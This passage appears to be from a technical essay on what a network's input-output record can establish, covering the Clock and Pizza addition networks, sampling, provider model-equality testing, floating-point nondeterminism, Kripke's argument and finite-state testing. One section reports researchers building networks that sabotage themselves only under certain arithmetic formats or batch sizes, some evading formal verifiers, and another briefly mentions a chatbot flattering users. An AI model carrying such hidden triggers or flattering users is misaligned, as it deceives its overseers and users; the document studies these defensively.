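A tester who can see the scores can therefore also try to tell the networks apart without looking inside. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, as a share of its overall variation. The share was 0.17 for their main Pizza network and 0.85 for their main Clock network. They treat a low value as the decisive sign of the Pizza algorithm, so their working definition of it is largely behavioural in the sense used earlier.

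Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They downloaded one Pizza network and one Clock network that Zhong's group had published, and looked at units that share a spacing. In both networks, the totals that these units compute before the ReLU form a flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle would produce. The Clock algorithm should have produced a bare circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern, and the researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) appeared when they built networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, but they argue that the disc is only a flattened torus and that all the networks belong to one family.

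*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes more abstractly what the networks share. By the Chinese remainder theorem, any whole number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 11 leaves remainders of 2 and 1. Each group of units in the trained networks does something similar but less exact. One group in a Pizza network favours answers about four apart, and other groups favour other spacings, so together they single out one answer. On this description, Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm with different low-level details.

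Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Their outputs can be compared without settling that, and the measured scores differ. If Moisescu-Pareja and her colleagues are right, the behavioural sign reflected a real difference in outputs, but Zhong's group inferred too large a difference in mechanism from it.

### One picture from two networks

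*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides an example with a closer match in outputs. Its networks take the position of a pixel and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a picture, which is the network's input-output record for that grid.

One of the pictures Kumar's group used is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15, and the site randomly changed the networks that produced them. The group converted the skull network into ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull on a 256 by 256 pixel grid. After 100,000 training steps, the two pictures looked the same.

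The networks differed inside. Each unit's activations can be drawn as a picture, and in the bred network these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, with separate units for features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull become symmetrical only in the final output, after twelve layers of what Kumar and colleagues describe as patchwork. When they changed one weight at a time, some changes to the bred network widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network only distorted the picture. The paper's examples show both networks at their best, but the full set is public. Butterfly and apple networks gave similar results.

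This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, because the skull networks mix several activation functions, including sines and bell curves, and their outputs match closely on a grid rather than exactly on a continuous patch. But it shows how little a near-perfect match in outputs can reveal about a network's internals.

Kumar and colleagues think the difference matters because a network with tidy internals should be easier to build on. They suspect that large language models have untidy internals. For instance, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 gets both right, but they point out that it could have either one procedure for counting things or several that now all work.

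The skull experiment is only indirect evidence for this. Changing one weight by hand is not the same as training, and there is no particular reason why a network that has to learn only a single picture would represent symmetry. Kumar's group accept that training on many skulls might produce tidier internals.

### One step of training

The two one-unit networks show more directly that networks with equal outputs can behave differently after the same training. Suppose their owner wants both to output 0 at *x* = 1, where they now output 6. She trains each for one step of gradient descent, using half the squared error, a common choice, as the error measure. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times the learning rate, here 0.01. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the error measure would grow if that weight increased.

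| | 3·relu(2*x*) | 1·relu(6*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at *x* = 1 before the step | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for the incoming weight | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Gradient for the outgoing weight | 6 × 2 = 12 | 6 × 6 = 36 |
| New incoming weight | 2 − 0.18 = 1.82 | 6 − 0.06 = 5.94 |
| New outgoing weight | 3 − 0.12 = 2.88 | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 |
| Output at *x* = 1 after the step | 5.24 | 3.80 |

Each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight, so the lopsided network changes much faster. The two networks now give different outputs for every positive input. At *x* = 10, one outputs about 52 and the other about 38.

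The ReLU theorems determine a network's weights only up to symmetries that include rescaling, so even if a network met all their conditions, its complete function would not determine how a step of ordinary gradient descent would change it. This does not affect the policy of a model whose weights stay fixed, but companies often train a model further after testing it, which produces a new model with its own policy. A tester could record the new model's behaviour, but she could not always have predicted it from the old model's record.

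## Which function a running network computes

The identifiability theorems treat a network as an exact formula. A tester, however, queries a computer that runs the network, and the computer rounds its numbers, serves many users at once and usually picks tokens at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call networks deterministic functions from an input embedding space to an output embedding space, and add that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a longer text, and a deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input. Whether they are right depends on what "the network" refers to. There are four candidates:

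- The ideal function is the formula itself, with exact real numbers and no rounding.
- The rounded function is what the formula gives if every number must fit a fixed format, such as 32 bits, and the arithmetic follows one fixed order.
- The deployed function is what a particular combination of hardware and software computes, in whatever order it does the arithmetic.
- The text distribution gives the probability of each possible reply, once the decoder has picked the tokens.

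The ideal and rounded functions are deterministic by definition, but the deployed function may not be. The text distribution is not a counterexample to determinism, because the claim covers only the network's output, and the decoder runs after that. A tester with black-box access sees only text, so she must account for the decoder's randomness before she can tell whether the deployed function is deterministic.

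### Sampling and the entries of the record

Most current software picks tokens with the Gumbel-max trick, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe step by step in *DiFR*. The software draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds the result to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. With this method, each token's chance of being picked is exactly the probability given by the softmax formula.

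In the example of "The dog chased", the scores were 2 for "cat", 1 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Suppose the random numbers are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 1.5, 2.2 and 0.4, so the decoder picks "ball". At a temperature of 0.5, they are 1.75, 1.6 and 0.25, so it picks "cat". At a temperature of 0, the random numbers have no effect and the decoder always picks "cat". This setting is called greedy decoding.

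Many services also filter the tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least *p*. If *p* is 0.9, top-p keeps only "cat" and "ball", whose probabilities add up to 0.901. The probability of "car" then drops from 0.099 to zero, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.73.

A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. But chatbot users normally can't see or set the seed, so an input-output record has to pair each input with a probability distribution over replies rather than a single reply.

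Estimating that distribution takes many runs. If an output has probability *p* and a tester runs the prompt *n* times independently, the standard error of the observed frequency, roughly its typical distance from *p*, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For "cat", 100 runs give a standard error of 0.047, so the observed frequency will be between 0.61 and 0.71 about two thirds of the time. Each extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many runs, so 10,000 runs reduce the standard error to 0.0047.

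A tester who can read token probabilities gets the figure 0.659 from a single query. She can also find the probability of a long reply without waiting for the model to produce it. She feeds the reply into the network, which computes the probabilities at every position in one pass, and multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens. This works even for replies too rare to turn up in any practical number of samples, provided she thinks to try them.

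The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a single prompt has about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible replies of 250 tokens, too many for a tester to write out.

### Comparing two distributions

Anyone who says that two models behave almost identically needs a measure of how far apart their distributions are. A common one is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the differences for the individual outputs, ignoring signs:

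TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the dog example raises the probability of "cat" from 0.66 to 0.86 and lowers "ball" by about 0.12 and "car" by about 0.08. The distance between the two distributions is therefore about 0.20. At this distance, a person who sees one token and knows that both settings are equally likely can correctly guess which one produced it at most 60% of the time. That limit would be 50% at a distance of 0 and 100% at a distance of 1.

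The distance between two policies can vary with the history, so anyone claiming that two policies are within 0.01 of each other should say whether that is the average or the maximum. They should also state the output length, because small differences accumulate. If two models' next-token distributions are never more than 0.001 apart, their distributions over 300-token replies can still be 0.26 apart.

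Several companies may offer the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and a customer can't see whether a company has changed it. For instance, the company may have saved money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can check for such changes. The customer collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then runs a statistical test of whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

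Long replies rarely repeat exactly, so counting identical ones in a small sample reveals little. The best test that Gao and colleagues found takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. If the service and the trusted copy have the same distribution of replies, a reply from one should match a reply from the other about as well as two replies from the same source match each other.

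Gao and colleagues tried the test on 25 prompts, with an average of ten replies per prompt from each source and at most 50 tokens each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across various kinds of quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text). It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from the original than a different model would have been.

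Failing this test is good evidence of a difference, but passing it is weaker evidence of equality. Suppose one service replies "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and another replies "yes no" or "no yes", also each half the time. The total variation distance between them is 1, because they never give the same reply. Yet "yes" makes up half the tokens at each position in both, so the test can't distinguish them, however many replies the customer collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be zero for different distributions. Other measures don't have this flaw but need far more samples.

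Sharing the seed makes the comparison much easier. Karvonen and colleagues had a provider and a checker run the same model with the same seed, and more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Since so little randomness remained, they could detect quantization to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The checker needs a copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

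The remaining mismatches, up to 2% of the tokens, are more surprising. The weights, the text and the random numbers were the same, so a deterministic function should have produced the same tokens.

### How rounding can change a token

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, gives an example that anyone can check:

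(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Writing 10²⁰ + 0.1 exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual 64-bit format holds about 16. In the first line, the computer therefore rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The company also added 1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, although the true sum is zero.

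The scores of a language model come from very long sums, so they depend slightly on the order of addition. This order varies, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that the cause is not the unpredictable finishing times of a graphics chip's parallel cores, as many people assumed. The software that runs language models rarely adds numbers in the order the cores finish. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

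A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch, so the batch size varies with the number of other users. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add up the partial results. The numbers computed for a user's request therefore depend on how busy the server is.

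A made-up example, using arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, shows how this can change a token. Suppose a user sends the same prompt twice at temperature zero. The score for "ball" is 1.01, and the score for "cat" is the sum of eight numbers, 1.00 followed by seven copies of 0.004. On a busy server, one core adds the eight numbers in order. The first step gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the same happens at every later step, so the final score is 1.00 and the network outputs "ball". On a quiet server, two cores add four numbers each. The first core gets 1.00 again, but the second gets 0.016, which needs no rounding. The total is 1.016, which rounds to 1.02, so the network outputs "cat".

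Real formats have more digits, so only near-ties can flip like this. But a long reply gives many chances for a near-tie, and after one flip the two replies continue from different text and can diverge further.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

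The frequency of 0.008 for "New York City" depends on the server's traffic, so it can't be recorded as the phrase's probability. The standard error formula would give a margin of 0.003, but it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. The same server could give a different frequency on a busier or quieter day, and repeating the test on the first day would not reveal this, however many runs were made.

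The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new kernels also slowed the system down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the new kernels, or 42 after one improvement.

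Engineers have since reduced the slowdown caused by batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted them. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), SGLang's slowdown was about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its model, describes versions with minimal overhead in both training and use.

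Others think rewriting the kernels is the wrong approach. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in it had to use the slower kernels. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it afterwards and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant matrix multiplications that took up to 36 times as long as standard ones. It instead pads each batch to a standard shape, so that ordinary kernels always add in the same order. *BlockLock* (November 2026) also fixes the shape of the batch instead of changing the kernels.

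This variation can be avoided by accepting slower computation, so it is not a permanent feature of neural networks. But batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same result only on the same kind of chip with the same software, so a service that uses several kinds of chip may still compute several slightly different functions.

### Proofs about the ideal network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed function can differ from the ideal one by any amount. They studied formal verification, in which programs called verifiers try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range. These proofs are about the ideal function.

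The researchers built a unit that adds three constants:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. A 32-bit number holds only 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the result is 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The unit's output therefore shows which number format is in use. The researchers connected the unit to a network that recognises handwritten digits so that a 0 would make the network give wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The images and weights were the same in both cases, so the trigger was the computer's settings and not a feature of the input.

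Other units detected the order in which numbers were added. One network got 0.11% of the images right when a graphics chip processed them one at a time and 98.11% when the same chip processed them in batches of ten. On an ordinary processor handling one image at a time, it scored 0.11% with one software library and 98.11% with another.

The verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested all caught the sabotaged network that reacted to batches of ten, but all missed the one that reacted to a change of number format. They also missed a network with a harder order detector, although it never misbehaved in any setting the researchers tried. If a network misbehaves only in 32-bit arithmetic, a proof that it behaves well can be correct for the ideal function and still be useless to someone who runs the network in 32 bits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020)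 had already reported inputs for which two verifiers gave false guarantees because of rounding.

Differences this large require someone to sabotage the network, and the experiment gives no reason to think ordinary training would produce them. It does show that a proof about the weights must also state how the computer will do the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues did not build a verifier that accounts for the arithmetic, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about the computer. A standard verification method becomes reliable if the order of operations, number format and rounding rules are all fixed and known, and the method follows them exactly.

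Behavioural testing has an advantage here, because a tester who queries the deployed system observes the function it computes, though only under the conditions of the test. For example, someone who downloaded the order-detecting network and tested it on a graphics chip in batches of ten would have found nothing wrong.

### Adding the missing inputs

One can make a running network deterministic again by treating everything that affects its output as part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues do some of this in their specification of a service, which includes the model's design and weights, the number format, the temperature, the top-k and top-p settings, and the seed. An exact match would also require specifying the batch, the chip and the software version.

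This makes the record much longer. If the original record has *N* histories, and there are 2³² possible seeds, 256 batch sizes and ten combinations of hardware and software, the new record has about 10¹³ × *N* entries.

Some mixture-of-experts models are even harder to test. These models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once, one user's text can affect which experts process the text of other users in the same batch, so the input includes everyone's text. For twenty-token prompts, adding one other user to the batch raises the number of possible inputs from about 9.5 × 10⁹³ to about 9 × 10¹⁸⁷.

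The record usually doesn't need to include the seed, because people want to know the policy, which is the probability of each token averaged over seeds. Two decoders carry out the same policy if each token has the same probability under both, even if they turn the same seed into different tokens.

Averaging over batches is harder because it requires deciding which traffic to average over. A record could use the server's typical traffic, but it would go out of date whenever that traffic changed. Or it could list every output that might occur under any conditions, without probabilities. Szász and colleagues define the deployed network's output in this second way, which suits a proof that an event never happens but can't express how likely an event is.

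The notation π(*a* | *h*) already includes the history, which may contain more than the tester typed. If a chatbot keeps notes about its users, two testers who type the same words may be testing different histories. The history also includes results from tools such as web search, since these reach the model as text, and the policy covers every possible result. But the combination of a model and a search engine is not a function of the prompt alone, because the web changes from day to day. Anyone who predicts what an AI agent will do when asked to book a flight is making a claim about such a combination, and needs to know about the airline's website as well as the model.

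### Kripke's argument about machines

No list of inputs covers hardware faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory, the network may produce an output that differs from its specification. An engineer would call that an error and leave it out of the record, but the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing about the machine itself justifies doing so.

Kripke put the argument in a long footnote to a 1982 book and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript. The argument is against functionalism, one version of which holds that mental states are like the states of a program running on the brain. That version assumes there is a fact about which program a physical object is running.

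A pocket calculator may have given the right answer to every multiplication anyone has entered, but its memory is limited, so there are numbers it could never multiply. Burgess invents an operation called "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some limit and zero for anything larger. If that limit is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, every answer the calculator will ever give fits both operations, so its answers alone can't settle whether it is multiplying or nultiplying.

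Kripke's main point is that it is circular to reply that the calculator would multiply larger numbers correctly if it had more memory and never broke down. Breaking down means failing to do what the machine is supposed to do, so one has to know which program it is running to identify a breakdown. Suppose that the calculator overheats and displays 0 for 6 × 7. It has malfunctioned if its program is to multiply, but not if its program is to multiply when cool and display 0 when hot. Wittgenstein, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Sébastien Gandon, had already remarked that people talk about machines as if their parts could never bend, break off or melt.

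Kripke's better-known argument about people has the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it with an operation called "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 means addition, not quaddition, by "plus". She might say that she would give the correct sum of any two numbers if her brain were large enough. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, and she might well go mad. If she also stipulates that she would carry out her intention to add, she assumes what she was supposed to establish, that she meant addition.

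One reply is that we can ask a calculator's designer which function it computes. Burgess accepts that people normally settle the matter this way, but the answer then comes from the designer's intentions rather than from the machine. Asking the designer also helps only partly with neural networks. Engineers intend a network to carry out particular arithmetic on particular weights, and their code specifies that arithmetic, so they can call a flipped bit an error. But they did not choose the network's policy or its algorithm. If they train a network to add, their intention establishes that it should add but doesn't establish that it does.

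Another reply is that the calculator multiplies because multiplication is the simplest operation that fits its answers. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis appeal instead to natural divisions in the world, which exist whether or not people find them simple. On this view, the calculator multiplies because multiplication is a more natural operation than nultiplication. Burgess finds this hard to believe but offers no argument against it. Stabler is more optimistic about the standard account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function, and argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that a minor addition to it avoids the circularity.

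In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) distinguishes what a system computes from what it should compute. What it computes depends on its internal structure, including how its parts work together and what they would do with other inputs, while what it should compute depends on something external, such as a designer's intentions or its evolutionary history. A damaged calculator malfunctions because the function it computes differs from the one it was built to compute. The distinction also applies to neural networks. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted honesty is carrying out its actual policy, which is a failure only relative to the developers' aims.

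Tucker's account is less helpful with momentary faults. He assumes, for simplicity, that a system always does what its structure disposes it to do. A calculator that gives one wrong answer in a billion violates this assumption, so his account leaves open whether that answer is part of the function the calculator computes.

Deciding which function a network computes matters less for a policy than for a description such as "it adds". The small transformers that did clock arithmetic accept only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a tester can try them all, leaving no enormous numbers on which a rival operation could differ. A policy can also include momentary faults, because its entries are probabilities. If memory errors change one answer in a billion, a record of the physical machine can include the wrong answer with that probability, without classing it as a malfunction. The problem returns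 when someone says that the network adds "apart from errors", because identifying errors requires a standard from outside the record.

### Which limits apply to interpretability too

Sampling noise is a problem for testers with black-box access, but they can solve it without mechanistic interpretability. They only need token probabilities, which they can read without knowing how the network computed them.

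Rounding affects both behavioural testing and mechanistic research. A mechanistic researcher who studies a copy of a model on her own computer can make her experiments perfectly reproducible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, by fixing the software and the batch size. Her explanation then describes the function her computer runs. To apply it to a commercial service, she has to assume that the service's chips and batches make no important difference, as does a tester who works on her own copy. Token scores can help either of them check this assumption. Rounding is unlikely to change the choice of token when the top two scores are far apart, but more likely to when they are nearly tied.

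Some faults are easier to find by testing than by examining the network's weights. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the system from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The fault was in the sampling, so even a complete explanation of the weights would not have revealed it. Anyone who compared the service's replies with those of a correctly running copy could have noticed it.

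If Kripke is right, his argument applies to both behavioural testing and looking inside, because opening the calculator reveals its circuits and voltages but not which events are faults. If Tucker is right, looking inside has an advantage. A researcher might find that the calculator's circuits multiply digit by digit, carry in the usual way and never check for enormous numbers. That would give her a reason to call the calculator a multiplier, one she could not get from any list of its past answers.

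## How far exhaustive testing and formal verification can reach

Testing can prove what a network does if it has few enough possible inputs. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a tester running a thousand queries per second can try them all in about 13 seconds. If every answer is right, she has proved that the network adds correctly modulo 113, though she hasn't learned how it does so. She doesn't have to assume that it treats similar inputs similarly, because she has tested every pair. If she can also read the score the network gives each possible answer, she has its full policy at any temperature.

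Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, exhaustively tested a tiny language model whose only tokens are 0 and 1 and which reads at most three tokens at a time. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. They ran the model on all 14 and wrote down the next-token probabilities, which gave them a complete input-output record.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Testing them all at a billion prompts per second would take 10⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. Faster computers don't help much, because each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 100,000, which cancels out nearly 17 doublings of computer speed. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe were a computer testing a billion prompts per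 second, together they would finish the twenty-token prompts in about 3,000 years, but the 25-token prompts would take about 3 × 10²⁸ years.

### Testing a machine with few states

A tester who knows something about how a system is built can sometimes prove what it does without trying every input. The classic case is the finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Each input produces a response and may move the machine to another state, and both depend only on the current state and the input. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. A version that locks again after each person has two states:

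| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response, becomes unlocked | "Locked", stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | "Free", becomes locked |

Suppose an engineer wants to check that a closed box works as specified. She can insert coins, push the bar and restart the box, but she can't see its state. People may insert coins and push the bar in any order, any number of times, so she would have to check infinitely many sequences.

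Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can establish that the box follows its design if it might contain any finite-state machine. Vaandrager and Melse give a short version of the argument. If the longest test has *N* inputs, the box could follow the design for *N* inputs and do something else afterwards. For instance, a turnstile that counts its inputs and stays open for good after the thousandth would pass every test of up to a thousand inputs. A longer test could catch this turnstile, but it would miss one that starts to misbehave only after that test ends.

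Moore also described combination-lock machines, which behave unusually only after one exact sequence of inputs. A lock with ten steps, each a coin or a push, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A language model with a trigger poses much the same problem for a tester, except that each step has 100,000 options instead of two.

### Chow's method

A turnstile that counts to a thousand needs about two thousand states, so an engineer who knew that the box had only a few states could rule out such a turnstile. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) turned this observation into a practical method. M. P. Vasilevskii had found the method independently. Chow wanted to check software designs against their specifications, but engineers also use it to check a closed box against a known design.

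The engineer needs an upper limit on the number of states in the box. From the design, she works out a sequence of inputs that reaches each state and a set of inputs that tells the states apart. The turnstile starts out locked, and one coin unlocks it. A push tells the states apart, since the response is "locked" in one and "free" in the other. She then brings the box to each state, tries each input there, and pushes the bar to find out where the box has ended up. Some of these sequences are just the beginnings of others. With C for a coin and P for a push, three tests remain:

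| Test | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| PP | "Locked", "locked" |
| CCP | None, none, "free" |
| CPP | None, "free", "locked" |

Suppose the box passes all three tests and has at most two states. A push at the start gives "locked" and a push after a coin gives "free", so the box must be in different states at those two points, and these are its only states. In PP, the second push also gives "locked", so pushing a locked turnstile leaves it locked. CCP shows in the same way that a second coin leaves it unlocked, and CPP shows that a push locks it again. The engineer now knows the response and the next state for every entry in the design, and can therefore predict what the box will do after any sequence of inputs of any length.

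The proof fails if the box may have three states. For example, it might be a turnstile that stores up to two paid entries, so that two coins let two people through. This turnstile passes all three tests, but on CCPP it outputs "free" twice where the design requires "free" and then "locked".

To allow for one extra state, the engineer puts one more arbitrary input before the final push. That gives six tests: PPP, PCP, CCCP, CCPP, CPCP and CPPP. The fourth exposes the two-coin turnstile. For *k* extra states, she needs 3 × 2^*k* tests, which comes to 3,072 for ten extra states and about three million for twenty. With more kinds of input, the cost rises faster. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests grows at most in proportion to

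*n*² × *I*^(*k*+1)

where *n* is the number of states in the design and *I* is the number of different inputs. If the inputs are 100,000 tokens, every extra state can multiply the number of tests by 100,000.

Chow applied the method with pencil and paper to three real designs. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs took about 400 tests, which uncovered eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs took 48 tests, one of which revealed a subtle error that two common kinds of test coverage could have missed. In each case he assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. He wrote that the limit on the number of states has to come from human judgment, so the proof depends on someone estimating that limit correctly.

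Vaandrager and Melse think such guesses are usually unrealistic for a closed box, because adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They prove that Chow's tests, and those of some related methods, cover many more machines than people had realised. The box may have many extra states, as long as each is at most *k* inputs away from a state that the engineer's chosen sequences reach. This is a more natural assumption about ordinary bugs. It doesn't hold for a lock with a long combination, whose last states are more than *k* inputs away from any state those sequences reach.

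### Learning a machine without a design

Chow's method compares a black box with a design, but nobody has such a design for a trained network's policy. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm works out an unknown finite-state machine without needing a design.

Suppose the box contains the two-coin turnstile, and a version of the algorithm for such machines starts by trying short sequences. A push gives "locked" at the start, "free" after one coin and "free" after two. One coin and two coins seem to lead to the same state, so the algorithm proposes the ordinary two-state turnstile. It then needs someone who knows the box to say whether the proposal is right and, if it is wrong, to supply a sequence on which it fails, such as CCPP. That sequence shows that one coin and two coins lead to different states, so the algorithm adds a third state, which makes its model correct.

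*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes the running time as polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of those numbers. The counterexamples are essential. A machine with only 22 states can accept a single password of twenty binary digits and reject everything else. Each rejected guess eliminates one password, so an unlucky tester may need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 queries. Angluin proves that the number stays this high even if the tester can also ask whether a proposed machine is right, provided she is never given a counterexample when it is wrong.

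With a real closed box, there is usually nobody who can say whether a proposed machine is correct. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) note in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* that people who use these algorithms commonly check each proposal with tests like Chow's, which again require a limit on the number of states. Angluin instead suggests trying random inputs, but the learned machine is then only probably close to correct, and only for inputs like the ones sampled. Kocsis and colleagues also extend Chow's method to machines whose next state isn't fully determined and to machines with numerical weights on their transitions, so the requirement of determinism isn't the main obstacle to using the method on language models.

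### The limit for a language model

The main obstacle is the number of states, although it is easy to bound. A language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Zekri and colleagues show that a model with a fixed window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Each state is a possible text in the window. The model moves to the next state by adding a token to the text and, if the window is full, dropping the oldest one. A model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens has roughly *T^K* states.

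GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so it had about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² possible steps from one state to the next, but the model was trained on only 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of text. If a tester allowed for 10⁹⁶²⁸ extra states in Chow's method, the number of tests would have more than 10⁹⁶²⁸ digits.

Running the model once on every possible text and reading off the token probabilities would be far quicker. A tester can put a language model in any state by typing the text, whereas the engineer had to work out which state the turnstile was in. Limiting the number of states therefore doesn't help her, because the states are the prompts she was trying to avoid enumerating.

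Testing only sensible prompts would reduce the number of tests, but could still leave far too many to run. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) notes that most sequences of tokens aren't valid language, and estimates the number of valid contexts as about *T* × *b*^(*K*−1), where *b* is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next. If *b* were 10, there would be 10²⁴ sensible prompts of twenty tokens, which would take 32 million years to test at a billion per second. These tests would also miss the model's responses to nonsense, which people looking for weaknesses can type. Many different texts may have the same effect on everything the model does next, in which case a much smaller machine would have the same policy. But the tester would need to know that in advance, because Moore's result shows that she can't establish it by testing alone.

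Exhaustive testing is infeasible for other computer systems too. Peleska (2008) observes that every computer system is a finite-state machine because its hardware is limited, but that the limit on the number of states is too large for exhaustive testing.

### Proving a property from the weights

Formal verification also avoids enumeration, by using the network's weights to calculate what the outputs can be across a whole region of inputs at once. It requires white-box access, but not an understanding of what any part of the network is for.

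The simplest version uses interval bounds, and a small network is enough to show how they work. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. One unit adds the inputs and the other subtracts them:

output = relu(*x* + *y*) − relu(*x* − *y*) + 0.5

The aim is to prove that the output is never negative. There are infinitely many pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1, so no list of tests could cover them all. The verifier instead works out the smallest and largest value that each step could produce:

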